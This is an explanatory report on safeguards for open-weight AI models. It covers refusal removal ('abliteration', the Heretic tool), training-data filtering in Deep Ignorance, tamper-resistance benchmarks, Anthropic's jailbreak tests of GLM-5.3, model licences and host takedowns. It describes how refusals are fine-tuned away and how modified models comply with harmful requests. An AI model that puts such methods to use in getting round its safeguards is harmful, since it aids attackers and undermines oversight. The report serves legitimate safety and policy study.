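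Weidmann's political argument is harder to dismiss. A few companies decide what models may say, and Weidmann told Michigan Public that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann argues that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. A person who disagrees with a company's rules about politics or sex has no vote on them, but can at least switch to another model if several are available.

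That is a good reason to have models with different rules, but not necessarily models with no rules. A variant that discussed politics freely but refused to help make explosives would answer most of the objection. Makers of uncensored variants usually try to remove refusals in general, including those that nearly everyone supports.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a more moderate case for open weights in a July 2026 letter. According to Wright, Huang argued that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models cheaply, and that a large community of researchers can help make effective safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter. The letter defends publishing weights, and someone could agree with all of it and still think people should leave the models' refusals in place.

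Several people in this debate have money at stake. Wright argues that American worries about open weights are at least as much about competition as safety. Anthropic sells closed models, Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones, and some of the most quoted critics lead security companies. These interests are a reason to look closely at which risks each side emphasises, but they do not make Anthropic's refusal scores wrong.

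George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the finished models to everyone. Heretic has narrowed the difference by greatly reducing the skill needed to remove refusals, but downloading a ready-made file is still easier.

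Andy Arditi contributed to the 2024 research on how models refuse requests, which made abliteration possible. Asked whether Hugging Face should allow the modified models, Arditi said, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Hugging Face has removed at least one model marketed for cyberattacks and left others up.

Security teams have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2026, attackers using AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its staff first tried to investigate with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked their work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident supports access to open weights more clearly than it supports uncensored variants, because the advice does not call for a model without refusals.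 Hunter also sees a use for modified models in law enforcement, where they could help simulate possible attacks.

It is unclear how much harm uncensored variants have caused, because they run on private computers and nobody can see the requests. Michigan Public describes the evidence as anecdotal. One example is a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, but *Guardrails Under Test* does not specify how many involved a modified model.

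Even *Guardrails Under Test*, which warns that stripped models are close to an ideal tool for terrorists, says it is not arguing against publishing weights. It calls instead for refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model, and says no developer has convincingly shown how to build them. Meanwhile, Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if hosts decide to take down abliterated models.

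## Safeguards built into the weights

Once an open-weight model is public, other people control its copies, along with the system prompt and any filter model that runs beside them. A developer that wants a safeguard to last has to build it into the weights before release.

Most developers build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but tools like Heretic let people with little skill undo that training. The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can produce little of it even after someone removes the refusals. Stability AI did this with sexual images for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

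### Refusing a question and not knowing the answer

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It usually learns to refuse later, from a much smaller set of examples. Suppose the pretraining data for Wren, the invented chat model, includes several hundred papers on what makes viruses more contagious, and Alder then trains Wren to decline questions on the subject. Wren still has the facts, and someone who trains it to stop refusing gets access to them.

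If Alder deletes the papers before pretraining, the same person gets a model that will answer but lacks the needed knowledge. That person would have to find suitable texts and train Wren on them. Casper and colleagues point out that knowledge is hard to remove from a model that has already learned it, so Alder can't easily get the same result after Wren is trained.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

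O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data and the others on versions from which they had removed text related to biological weapons.

The filter first flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list the researchers had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. About 8% of the pretraining documents met this test, many of them harmless. The strictest version deleted every flagged document. For another model, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classified as safe, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

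To avoid handling real weapons information, the researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about related but less dangerous biology. The test was easy to game because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

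The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. This is encouraging, but the models were weaker than others of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to hold a conversation. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss. A developer making a model for hospitals would need to check its medical knowledge in much more detail.

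The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights), covering about 300 million tokens of text. That is more than ten times as much training as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand.

The filter's effect also lasted when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Someone modifying a model with good intentions could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but would be much less likely to undo the filter's effect.

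The researchers also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to make the right answers harder to recover, but this often raised the models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models better at guessing.

### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

The full attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, well within a small company's budget. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the training text to be the bigger obstacle. Making the WMDP data and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, and a collection with truly dangerous details would be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how good such a collection would need to be.

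The argument is fairly convincing about a lone amateur but weaker about a government laboratory, which may already have the text and the experts. It also assumes that each attacker has to retrain the model, when one capable group could publish a retrained version for everyone else.

A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, because they lacked specialised knowledge but could still use the text they were given. A chat program with web search might find such a passage by itself.

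O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits how much extra help the model gives. This limit is less reassuring for a more capable model, which might explain or combine papers that the person could not understand. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this weakness by giving only trusted customers access to a database of sensitive research, but anyone who downloads a model can connect it to any database.

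Combining the filter with circuit breaking made the models much worse at using a passage in the prompt. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied such a passage.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Circuit breaking is one of several methods meant to make a finished model harder to modify. In another, the developer simulates an attack by training the model on harmful examples, sees how quickly the unwanted behaviour returns, and adjusts the weights so that it returns more slowly next time. A developer could apply this method to an existing model rather than building a new one from scratch.

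So far these methods have given little protection. In the November talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that the best withstood a few dozen steps of harmful training, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Methods that try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject do no better. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning.

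Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite a review that found independent testers could usually break the best defences within several hundred steps. Each paper had used its own attacks and measurements, so Hossain and colleagues built a common test.

### The Waterloo tests

The University of Waterloo in Canada and the nonprofit research group FAR.AI led the study. The university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as some of the most popular available. They were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

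Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Some used harmless training data, to imitate a modifier who weakens a safeguard by accident, and others were deliberate attacks. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result, provided the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, an attack could count as successful even if it produced a model that complied with every request but scored poorly on the test. One Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18% this way.

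A grading program then scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. With the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, Mistral's chat model, started with weaker safeguards, scoring 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

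Hardening made little difference. The most successful hardened model lowered the score after the worst attack by 0.12, but it got about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original, so few people would choose to use it. Another hardened model kept its knowledge but scored 0.87 after the worst attack, compared with 0.88 for the original.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full attacks. They tuned two of the seven against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. One of these, Booster, then cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence might protect someone who modifies a model using data that happens to contain a few harmful examples. The full-strength attack still pushed the score to at least 0.82 with either defence. These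 newer results give no reason to raise Casper's estimate.

Larger models may be no safer. In early tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller models. The study tested only refusals, so its results do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory, still considers open-weight models essential for research and accountability, according to the University of Waterloo. Saad Hossain, who led the study, wants governments to assess models more rigorously before using them in public services. Repeating the refusal tests after adapting a model would be a practical step, since even harmless training weakened refusals in the study.

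### Testing the worst version before release

If a developer tests only the model it plans to publish, it learns little about the versions that others will make. It can instead build the most harmful modified version it can, as an attacker would, and measure what that version can do. If that version is too dangerous, the developer can still remove material from the training data or keep the weights private. A research agenda that more than 100 contributors drew up after a meeting in Singapore lists this kind of testing among the priorities for open-weight models (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

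Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks that could help an attacker. The copies still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and the company published the weights. Casper and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that one attempt at data filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, which developers seldom publish.

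Worst-case testing has limits too. A developer can try only the attacks it knows about, and someone may find a better one after the release. Also, if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

A 2026 case shows how a delayed release can fall short of this kind of test. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model's safety during that time. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

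Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the last of these protections is part of the weights. The company does not appear to have said whether its partners tested a copy of the model without refusals.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Anthropic tested a copy of GLM-5.3 with modified weights a month after the release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes three simple techniques for getting the model to carry out simulated attacks. The least effective needed only a misleading prompt and worked 64% of the time. The copy with modified weights complied every time. Anthropic ran each technique 50 times (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*).

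The copy described in the previous section rarely refused harmful requests and kept its abilities. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on the computing needed to make it, and other people put modified versions online within days of the release.

GLM-5.3 is also good at hacking. In one test, it built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted partly because of such abilities, succeeded in 56. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

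The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks, but placed it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best American model at 100% on the test that used Chrome's engine. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

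Fasano and colleagues also report that the techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, Claude refused the misleading prompt, but the other two techniques could not be used because Anthropic's service does not give customers the necessary access. Most of Claude's advantage here therefore came from keeping the weights private rather than from training.

The practical effect of these abilities is less clear. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. But the weights had been available for only about five weeks, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, also needs data-centre hardware, which attackers would have to rent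 if they didn't have it.

### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering training data works best when a harm depends on precise knowledge found in a small part of that data. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this knowledge from a model's propensities, such as its readiness to insult people or go along with a harmful request. A model can pick up an insulting tone from almost any part of the data, and insults can use ordinary words. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate, possibly because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

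| Harm | How well filtering suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Well | It depends on specialised facts that most users never need |
| Help with cyberattacks | Uncertain, probably poorly | Programmers and defenders need much of the same knowledge |
| Harassment and offensive text | Poorly | It takes little specialised knowledge |
| Sexual images of real people | Partly | A model that has seen little nudity draws it badly, but others can train it on more or use another model |

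Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering protects a model better than filtering out narrow topics. But broad filters also remove more of what legitimate users want. A company whose customers are mostly programmers can give up some virology much more easily than computer security.

Developers still have to rely on refusals to prevent harassment, and some copies of a model will lack them. A developer that wants its model to write good code may find that no filter sufficiently reduces the risk of cyberattacks. If the most harmful version it can build in testing is too dangerous, the remaining safeguard is to keep the weights private.

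## Licence terms that require safeguards to be passed on

A developer that cannot build a lasting safeguard into a model's weights can still set conditions on their use in the licence. Some licences require everyone who republishes the model to pass these conditions on. Most of the conditions restrict what the model may be used for and do not require any technical safeguard. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, also requires people to filter or review what its models produce.

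### Four kinds of licence

Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and other contributors to Stable Diffusion released its weights under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022). An attachment lists 11 forbidden uses, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who republishes the model or a variant, or who only offers the model through a website, must include these restrictions in the next recipient's terms, provide a copy of the licence and mark the files they changed. Beyond these requirements, the maker of a variant can choose different terms.

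Stable Diffusion's licence does not require a filter, so the programmers who deleted the model's safety checker did not breach the licence by doing so. The licence's 11 restrictions also overlap very little with what the checker blocks. The checker blocks sexual pictures of consenting adults, which none of the restrictions covers, and cannot recognise the harassment that the licence forbids.

A variant can therefore have the right licence and still be distributed without the safeguard. Kernel's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 NSFW REALISM Model Card* names the licence and describes the model as intended for use "with the Safety Checker", which would black out the NSFW pictures the variant is named for. Kernel seems to have copied most of the card from the original model's card.

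The developers also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Neither term has much effect on weights stored on a private computer, and many people kept using version 1.5 after 2.0 came out. It is unclear whether a separately trained model counts as a later version.

Meta lists forbidden uses in a separate policy, which the *Llama 3.2 Community License* and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* both make part of the agreement. Redistributors must include a notice that names the licence. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids, for example, using the model with outside tools designed to generate unlawful content, and it lists where to report violations. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also prohibited deliberately removing safety measures, so making an uncensored variant probably breaches it. But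 a company that builds an app on Llama does not have to add a filter.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* is the only one of these licences that requires a safeguard. Anyone who uses or distributes a FLUX model must either run filters that prevent unlawful or infringing content, or make sure that pictures are reviewed for such content before anyone shares or displays them. The filters can be the company's or the user's or distributor's own. According to the model card reproduced in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, the repository for that model includes filters that check the input and output for sexual material and intellectual property infringement.

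This choice makes it unclear whether removing a filter breaches the licence. Someone who deletes the supplied filter and looks at every picture before sharing it seems to comply. But another clause forbids removing "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model. If that includes the supplied filters, even replacing one with a better filter would be a breach, although the first clause appears to allow it.

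The required filter is narrower than the safety checker because it has to stop unlawful and infringing pictures, not nudity in general. The licence separately bans using the model to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who did not consent.

Apache 2.0 and MIT, two licences written for ordinary software, do not restrict how a model is used. They mainly require people who redistribute the model to keep the licence text and copyright notices.

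| | Open RAIL-M | Llama | FLUX non-commercial | Apache 2.0 and MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Everyone who uses or republishes the model | The same | The same | Mainly those who republish it |
| Forbidden uses | 11, listed in the licence | Listed in a separate policy | Listed in the licence; also all commercial use of the model | None |
| Required safeguard | None | None | A filter or a review of the pictures | None |
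| Is removing a filter a breach? | No | Probably, if the filter counts as a safety measure | Yes, if nobody reviews the pictures; otherwise unclear | No |
| What the developer can do about a breach | Sue; restrict use remotely, where that is possible | End the licence and demand deletion; sue | The licence ends automatically; sue, and claim costs from the user | Sue over missing notices |

### Licences on recent models

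Several leading developers of language models have chosen permissive licences. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 and, in a short policy, asks users to obey the law. Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for its Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek used MIT for R1. Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which required redistributors to pass on a copy of those terms and forbade uses such as sexual chatbots, but it switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Removing the refusals from one of these permissively licensed models and publishing the result does not breach its licence.

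Meta has also moved away from the Llama licence. It released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*. The much larger Muse Spark Open followed in October 2026 under a new "Muse Model License". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes only the licence's commercial terms, which let many developers use the model for free. For safety, the announcement cites extra training and pre-release tests, so Meta's approach relies mostly on the kind of safeguard that the Waterloo researchers found easy to undo.

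Other developers still borrow from Open RAIL-M. Lightricks's January 2026 licence for its video model LTX-2 copies some of the definitions so closely that it lists a chatbot and a translator as examples of what someone might build with the model.

### One FLUX model from developer to user

Suppose Ana downloads FLUX.2 klein 9B, trains it further on watercolours and publishes the variant. Ben compresses her variant to fit on a home graphics card. Carla adds Ben's version to a free desktop program, and Dan uses the program to make pictures. The table shows how the terms of the non-commercial licence apply to each of them.

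| Person | What they must pass on | Filter or review |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The licence, a notice crediting Black Forest Labs, and a statement that she changed the model | For pictures she makes |
| Ben | The same, including a statement about his own changes | For any test pictures he makes |
| Carla | The licence and notice, if her program includes the model; probably nothing if it only links to Ben's page | For any test pictures she makes |
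| Dan | Nothing, unless he shares the model | For every picture he makes |

The licence requires each person to filter or review the output from their own use, but it does not clearly require anyone to pass on a working filter. Ana can publish the weights alone, with the right notices. Ben's compressed file may contain only weights, and if Carla does not add a filter, Dan gets none. Dan can still comply by checking each picture before he shares it, but only if he knows he has to.

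Black Forest Labs could argue that Carla is partly responsible, because the licence forbids helping others break its restrictions. That argument would be strong against a program advertised for undressing people, but weak against an ordinary image editor whose author never thought about filters.

Dan carries most of the legal risk. If someone sues Black Forest Labs over a picture he made, the licence requires him to cover the company's losses, and it expressly mentions claims that arise from a missing filter. He is probably the person in the chain who knows least about the licence. He is allowed to sell his pictures, though, because the licence bans commercial use of the model but not of lawful output.

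The notices can also get lost by accident. Ben might put them in a text file beside the model, as the licence suggests. If someone copies only the model file to another site, the new copy won't include the notices.

Now suppose Carla runs the model on her own server and lets people use it through a website. The non-commercial licence does not allow this, even if the site is free, because it excludes any use "in direct interactions with" end users. She needs a paid licence, which gives Black Forest Labs much more control.

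Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) repeat the duty to filter or review and let the company require filters that it provides or endorses. Customers must report data such as the number of images they generate. They may build the model into their own application but may not give the model to others. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) are nearly the same, except that any filter the company requires must be "reasonable".

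Under both sets of terms, Black Forest Labs can also order a customer to delete a model. This is probably the closest a developer of open weights can get to recalling a product. The order works only if the customer obeys, but the company knows who its customers are.

Invoke, which makes a front-end for image generation, is an example of how these terms can reach users. It had a contract with Black Forest Labs and another with its subscribers. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) applied to subscribers who used FLUX on its hosted service, and they accepted the terms by buying or using a plan that included the model. Ben has no such contract with the people who download his file.

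### How often licence terms get lost

Two large studies from 2025 measured what happens to licences as models move from one person to the next. The first looked at variants on Hugging Face, and the second followed models into apps on GitHub.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models. They compared the licence of each variant with that of the model it came from and found a change in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive licences to more permissive ones. Variants that dropped Gemma's old terms, for example, most often adopted Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions.

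Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain some of the licence changes. The same study found that a variant's model card was on average about half as long as the original's, and that around 30% of variants' cards included wording that suggests software wrote them. A developer who puts so little effort into documentation may also pick a familiar licence without checking whether the original's licence allows it.

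Open RAIL-M allows different terms for a variant as long as the use restrictions stay, so a changed licence label does not prove a breach. Even if the label is unchanged, the uploader might not have included the licence text. Still, about 85% of the pairs kept the same label, so most people who publish variants seem to copy at least the licence's name.

The losses look much worse once a model goes into an app. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code to exclude programs that only named a model in a comment and did not run it, which left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They used another tool to read the licence and notice files in each project.

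They next compared each model's licence with those of the projects that used it. In 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project broke the model's licence, as judged by their rules. When the model had a licence written specifically for AI models, which often contains use restrictions, the project kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4% of links. In almost all the others, the project had a permissive licence.

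The 35.5% depends heavily on one rule. Jewitt and colleagues found that AI licences commonly require apps to include the original terms, even if the app's own code has a different licence. They therefore counted a violation when a project used a model with an AI licence but had only a permissive licence itself. This accounts for 109,214 of the violations:

(128,568 − 109,214) ÷ 362,424 ≈ 5.3%

Without that group, the rate would be about 5%. The European Commission's rules for comparing licences, which were not designed for AI models, give a violation rate of 3.2%.

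The rule seems right for an app that includes the weights. But many programs contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone first runs them. A developer can publish such a program's code under MIT without changing the model's licence, and might not be distributing the model. Jewitt and colleagues did not separate these cases, so the rate of legal breaches could be far below 35.5%. Their results also depend on labels that uploaders may have got wrong.

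The 0.4% figure still shows that someone who reads the licence files of a typical app will not learn that the model's licence forbids certain uses, whoever is legally at fault. This should be fairly easy to fix. The researchers' tool could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in apps, and a front-end could show the model's licence before downloading the model.

### Who could enforce a use restriction

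Copyright matters here because it binds even people who never agreed to the licence, whereas a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. If a developer owns the copyright in a set of weights, nobody may copy them without permission, and the developer can attach conditions to that permission. Dan would need permission even if he got the file from a friend and never saw the licence.

Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled. Copyright normally protects things that people create, but a computer calculates the weights, and nobody at Black Forest Labs chose any of the billions of numbers in a FLUX model. The company could reply that the weights reflect its staff's creative choices in selecting the training data and designing the training process. Courts in different countries may disagree. Open RAIL-M defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised,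 which presupposes that the copyright exists. Copyright more clearly protects the code and documentation released with a model, but a redistributor can leave those out.

Developers therefore rely on contracts as well. To download FLUX.2 [dev] from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page on Hugging Face, a visitor must log in, share contact details and click "Agree". This gives the company good evidence of who accepted the licence. A person who downloads a redistributor's copy may never see that button. Under the licence, downloading the model counts as agreement, but agreement would be harder to prove in court against someone who had no reason to know the terms existed.

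Even if the terms are binding, it may be unclear who can sue. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) examined a closely related licence from BigScience, the research project that made the language model BLOOM. Like Stable Diffusion's licence, it requires the use restrictions to be included as "an enforceable provision", but Mitchell points out that it does not specify who may enforce them, or whether anyone must. If a company improves BigScience's model and a stranger uses the new version to harass someone, the victim, the company and BigScience might each have a claim, or the victim might have none.

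Mitchell compares this with the Software Freedom Conservancy's lawsuit against Vizio. The Conservancy, a nonprofit, had bought Vizio televisions and sued for the source code that a software licence required the company to share. It had neither written the licence nor received it from the developers, but argued that it could enforce the terms as a buyer. A victim of harassment could try a similar argument under Open RAIL-M.

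Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence for FLUX forbids making intimate images of people without their consent, but it gives no rights to anyone outside the agreement. If someone used FLUX to make a fake nude from a woman's photograph, she could not sue that person under the licence and would have to rely on other law.

Mitchell describes a stronger licence that would require developers of variants to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and would allow victims to sue. Mitchell believes the threat of a lawsuit alone can deter people if they can be found and take the threat seriously. But a small volunteer project may be unable to afford a lawyer, and might choose a model with a simpler licence to avoid a duty to sue its own users.

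No developer appears to have sued anyone over a use restriction in a model licence. Individuals and foreign armies may be able to ignore these terms, as the military case cited by Özcan and colleagues suggests, but companies with customers are more likely to comply. RunDiffusion, for example, dropped InsightFace's face-swap model because of its non-commercial licence, apparently without being sued.

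A developer can also report a breach to the host that stores the file, which is quicker and cheaper than suing. Gorwa and Veale, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), describe Hugging Face as a potentially influential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many organisations distribute their models through it. A report could work against Ana or Ben, but not Dan, whose copy is on his own computer.

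### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers object to use restrictions on principle. An open-source licence is supposed to let people use software for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of work. The European Open Source AI Index accordingly lists the Llama 4 licence as one the Initiative does not recognise, and notes the same about FLUX.2 [dev] (European Open Source AI Index, 2026).

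There are practical reasons for the principle. A restriction written in advance can block uses that most people would welcome. Open RAIL-M forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, so a hospital that adapted a model for either purpose would be in breach even if it tested the model carefully. The ban makes little sense for an image generator like Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's developers adapted their licence from BLOOM's, which is probably where the ban came from. A developer who combines several models in one program may also have to follow several lists of forbidden uses, and might need a lawyer to know whether the lists are compatible.

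Supporters of Open RAIL accept that its licences restrict behaviour but value the freedom that remains. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes a class of licence that promotes free use and redistribution while keeping the restrictions. People can still study, change and share the model without paying. Mitchell criticises the drafting but distinguishes this kind of licence from one that gives "every would-be abuser legal comfort".

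This reply is most convincing for narrow bans on acts that almost everyone condemns, such as making sexual images of children. But those acts are usually crimes already, so a licence adds little beyond letting the developer take action too, which developers have shown no eagerness to do. Broader bans go further than the law and are the most likely to stop a well-intentioned hospital or researcher.

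A filter requirement avoids some of this problem because it does not exclude any profession and it requires a business to take precautions before anyone is harmed. Black Forest Labs' version would do more if it required people who republish a model to include a working filter, switched on by default. A user could still remove the filter, but someone like Dan would no longer go without one just because nobody earlier in the chain had included it.

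## What Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai remove

A host can remove a file without going to court over its licence. Hugging Face stores models of every kind, GitHub mostly stores code, and Civitai specialises in image generation. All three forbid sexual images of real people made without their consent, but they differ in how they identify files made to produce such images and in what prompts them to act.

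### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy bans material designed to damage or break into computer systems, and material that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, lists these among violations "subject to immediate action". The policy also bans sexual content that involves minors or lacks the consent of the people in it, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The company can remove a file, or suspend or close the account that uploaded it. An uploader who objects can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* dates the text to April 2025 and had recorded no change by October 2026.

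Hugging Face encourages a repository's author and its critics to find a solution together, often in public discussion, and intervenes "only when necessary", according to its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023). This may work well when two developers disagree about a biased dataset, but it works poorly for a woman who finds a model of her own face, because the process would have her argue in public with the person who made it. She can complain privately instead, but first she has to know that the model exists.

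Thousands of uncensored variants remain on Hugging Face, and its policy does not clearly forbid them. A model without refusals may write malware for anyone who asks, but it will also answer a novelist's questions, so it is hard to call it "designed" for break-ins. Another clause lets the company restrict models outside the listed categories case by case, so it could act against these variants but has chosen to leave most of them up. ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria for such restrictions.

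In early October 2026 it removed a variant of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, but its name didn't mention attacks. Visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. An attacker might find the second model just as useful as the first.

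If Hugging Face removed the model because of its name, an uploader can satisfy the rule by choosing a duller one. But names don't explain everything, because Stokel-Walker also found variants from other uploaders that were openly advertised for use in attacks. One was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it on ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others. Some offensive work is legitimate, since companies pay people to attack their systems and report the weak points, but that defence applies equally to the removed model.

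Sexual images of real people leave less room for interpretation. By June 2026, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, one user had uploaded more than a dozen tools for making nude deepfakes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The tools were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model, in this case to reproduce one person's likeness. Their filenames included the name of a model used mainly for pornography, so Hugging Face could have found them with a text search.

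Journalists had raised the same problem a year earlier. In July 2025, Hugging Face removed some of the models Transformer had sent it links to, but left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Most of the uploaders from that investigation still had accounts in June 2026, although some or all of their content was gone. The company seems to act on links from reporters without looking very hard for similar files.

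In an older case, a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that generated singing in the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. The co-founder said the underlying software's terms ruled out models for "political purposes", and that Hugging Face itself banned impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that the site continued to host models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice. A host can therefore enforce another party's use restrictions without a lawsuit, but it can also enforce them unevenly.

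In September 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and would keep the platform open to "every model builder". As of late October the sale had not closed, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia "a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

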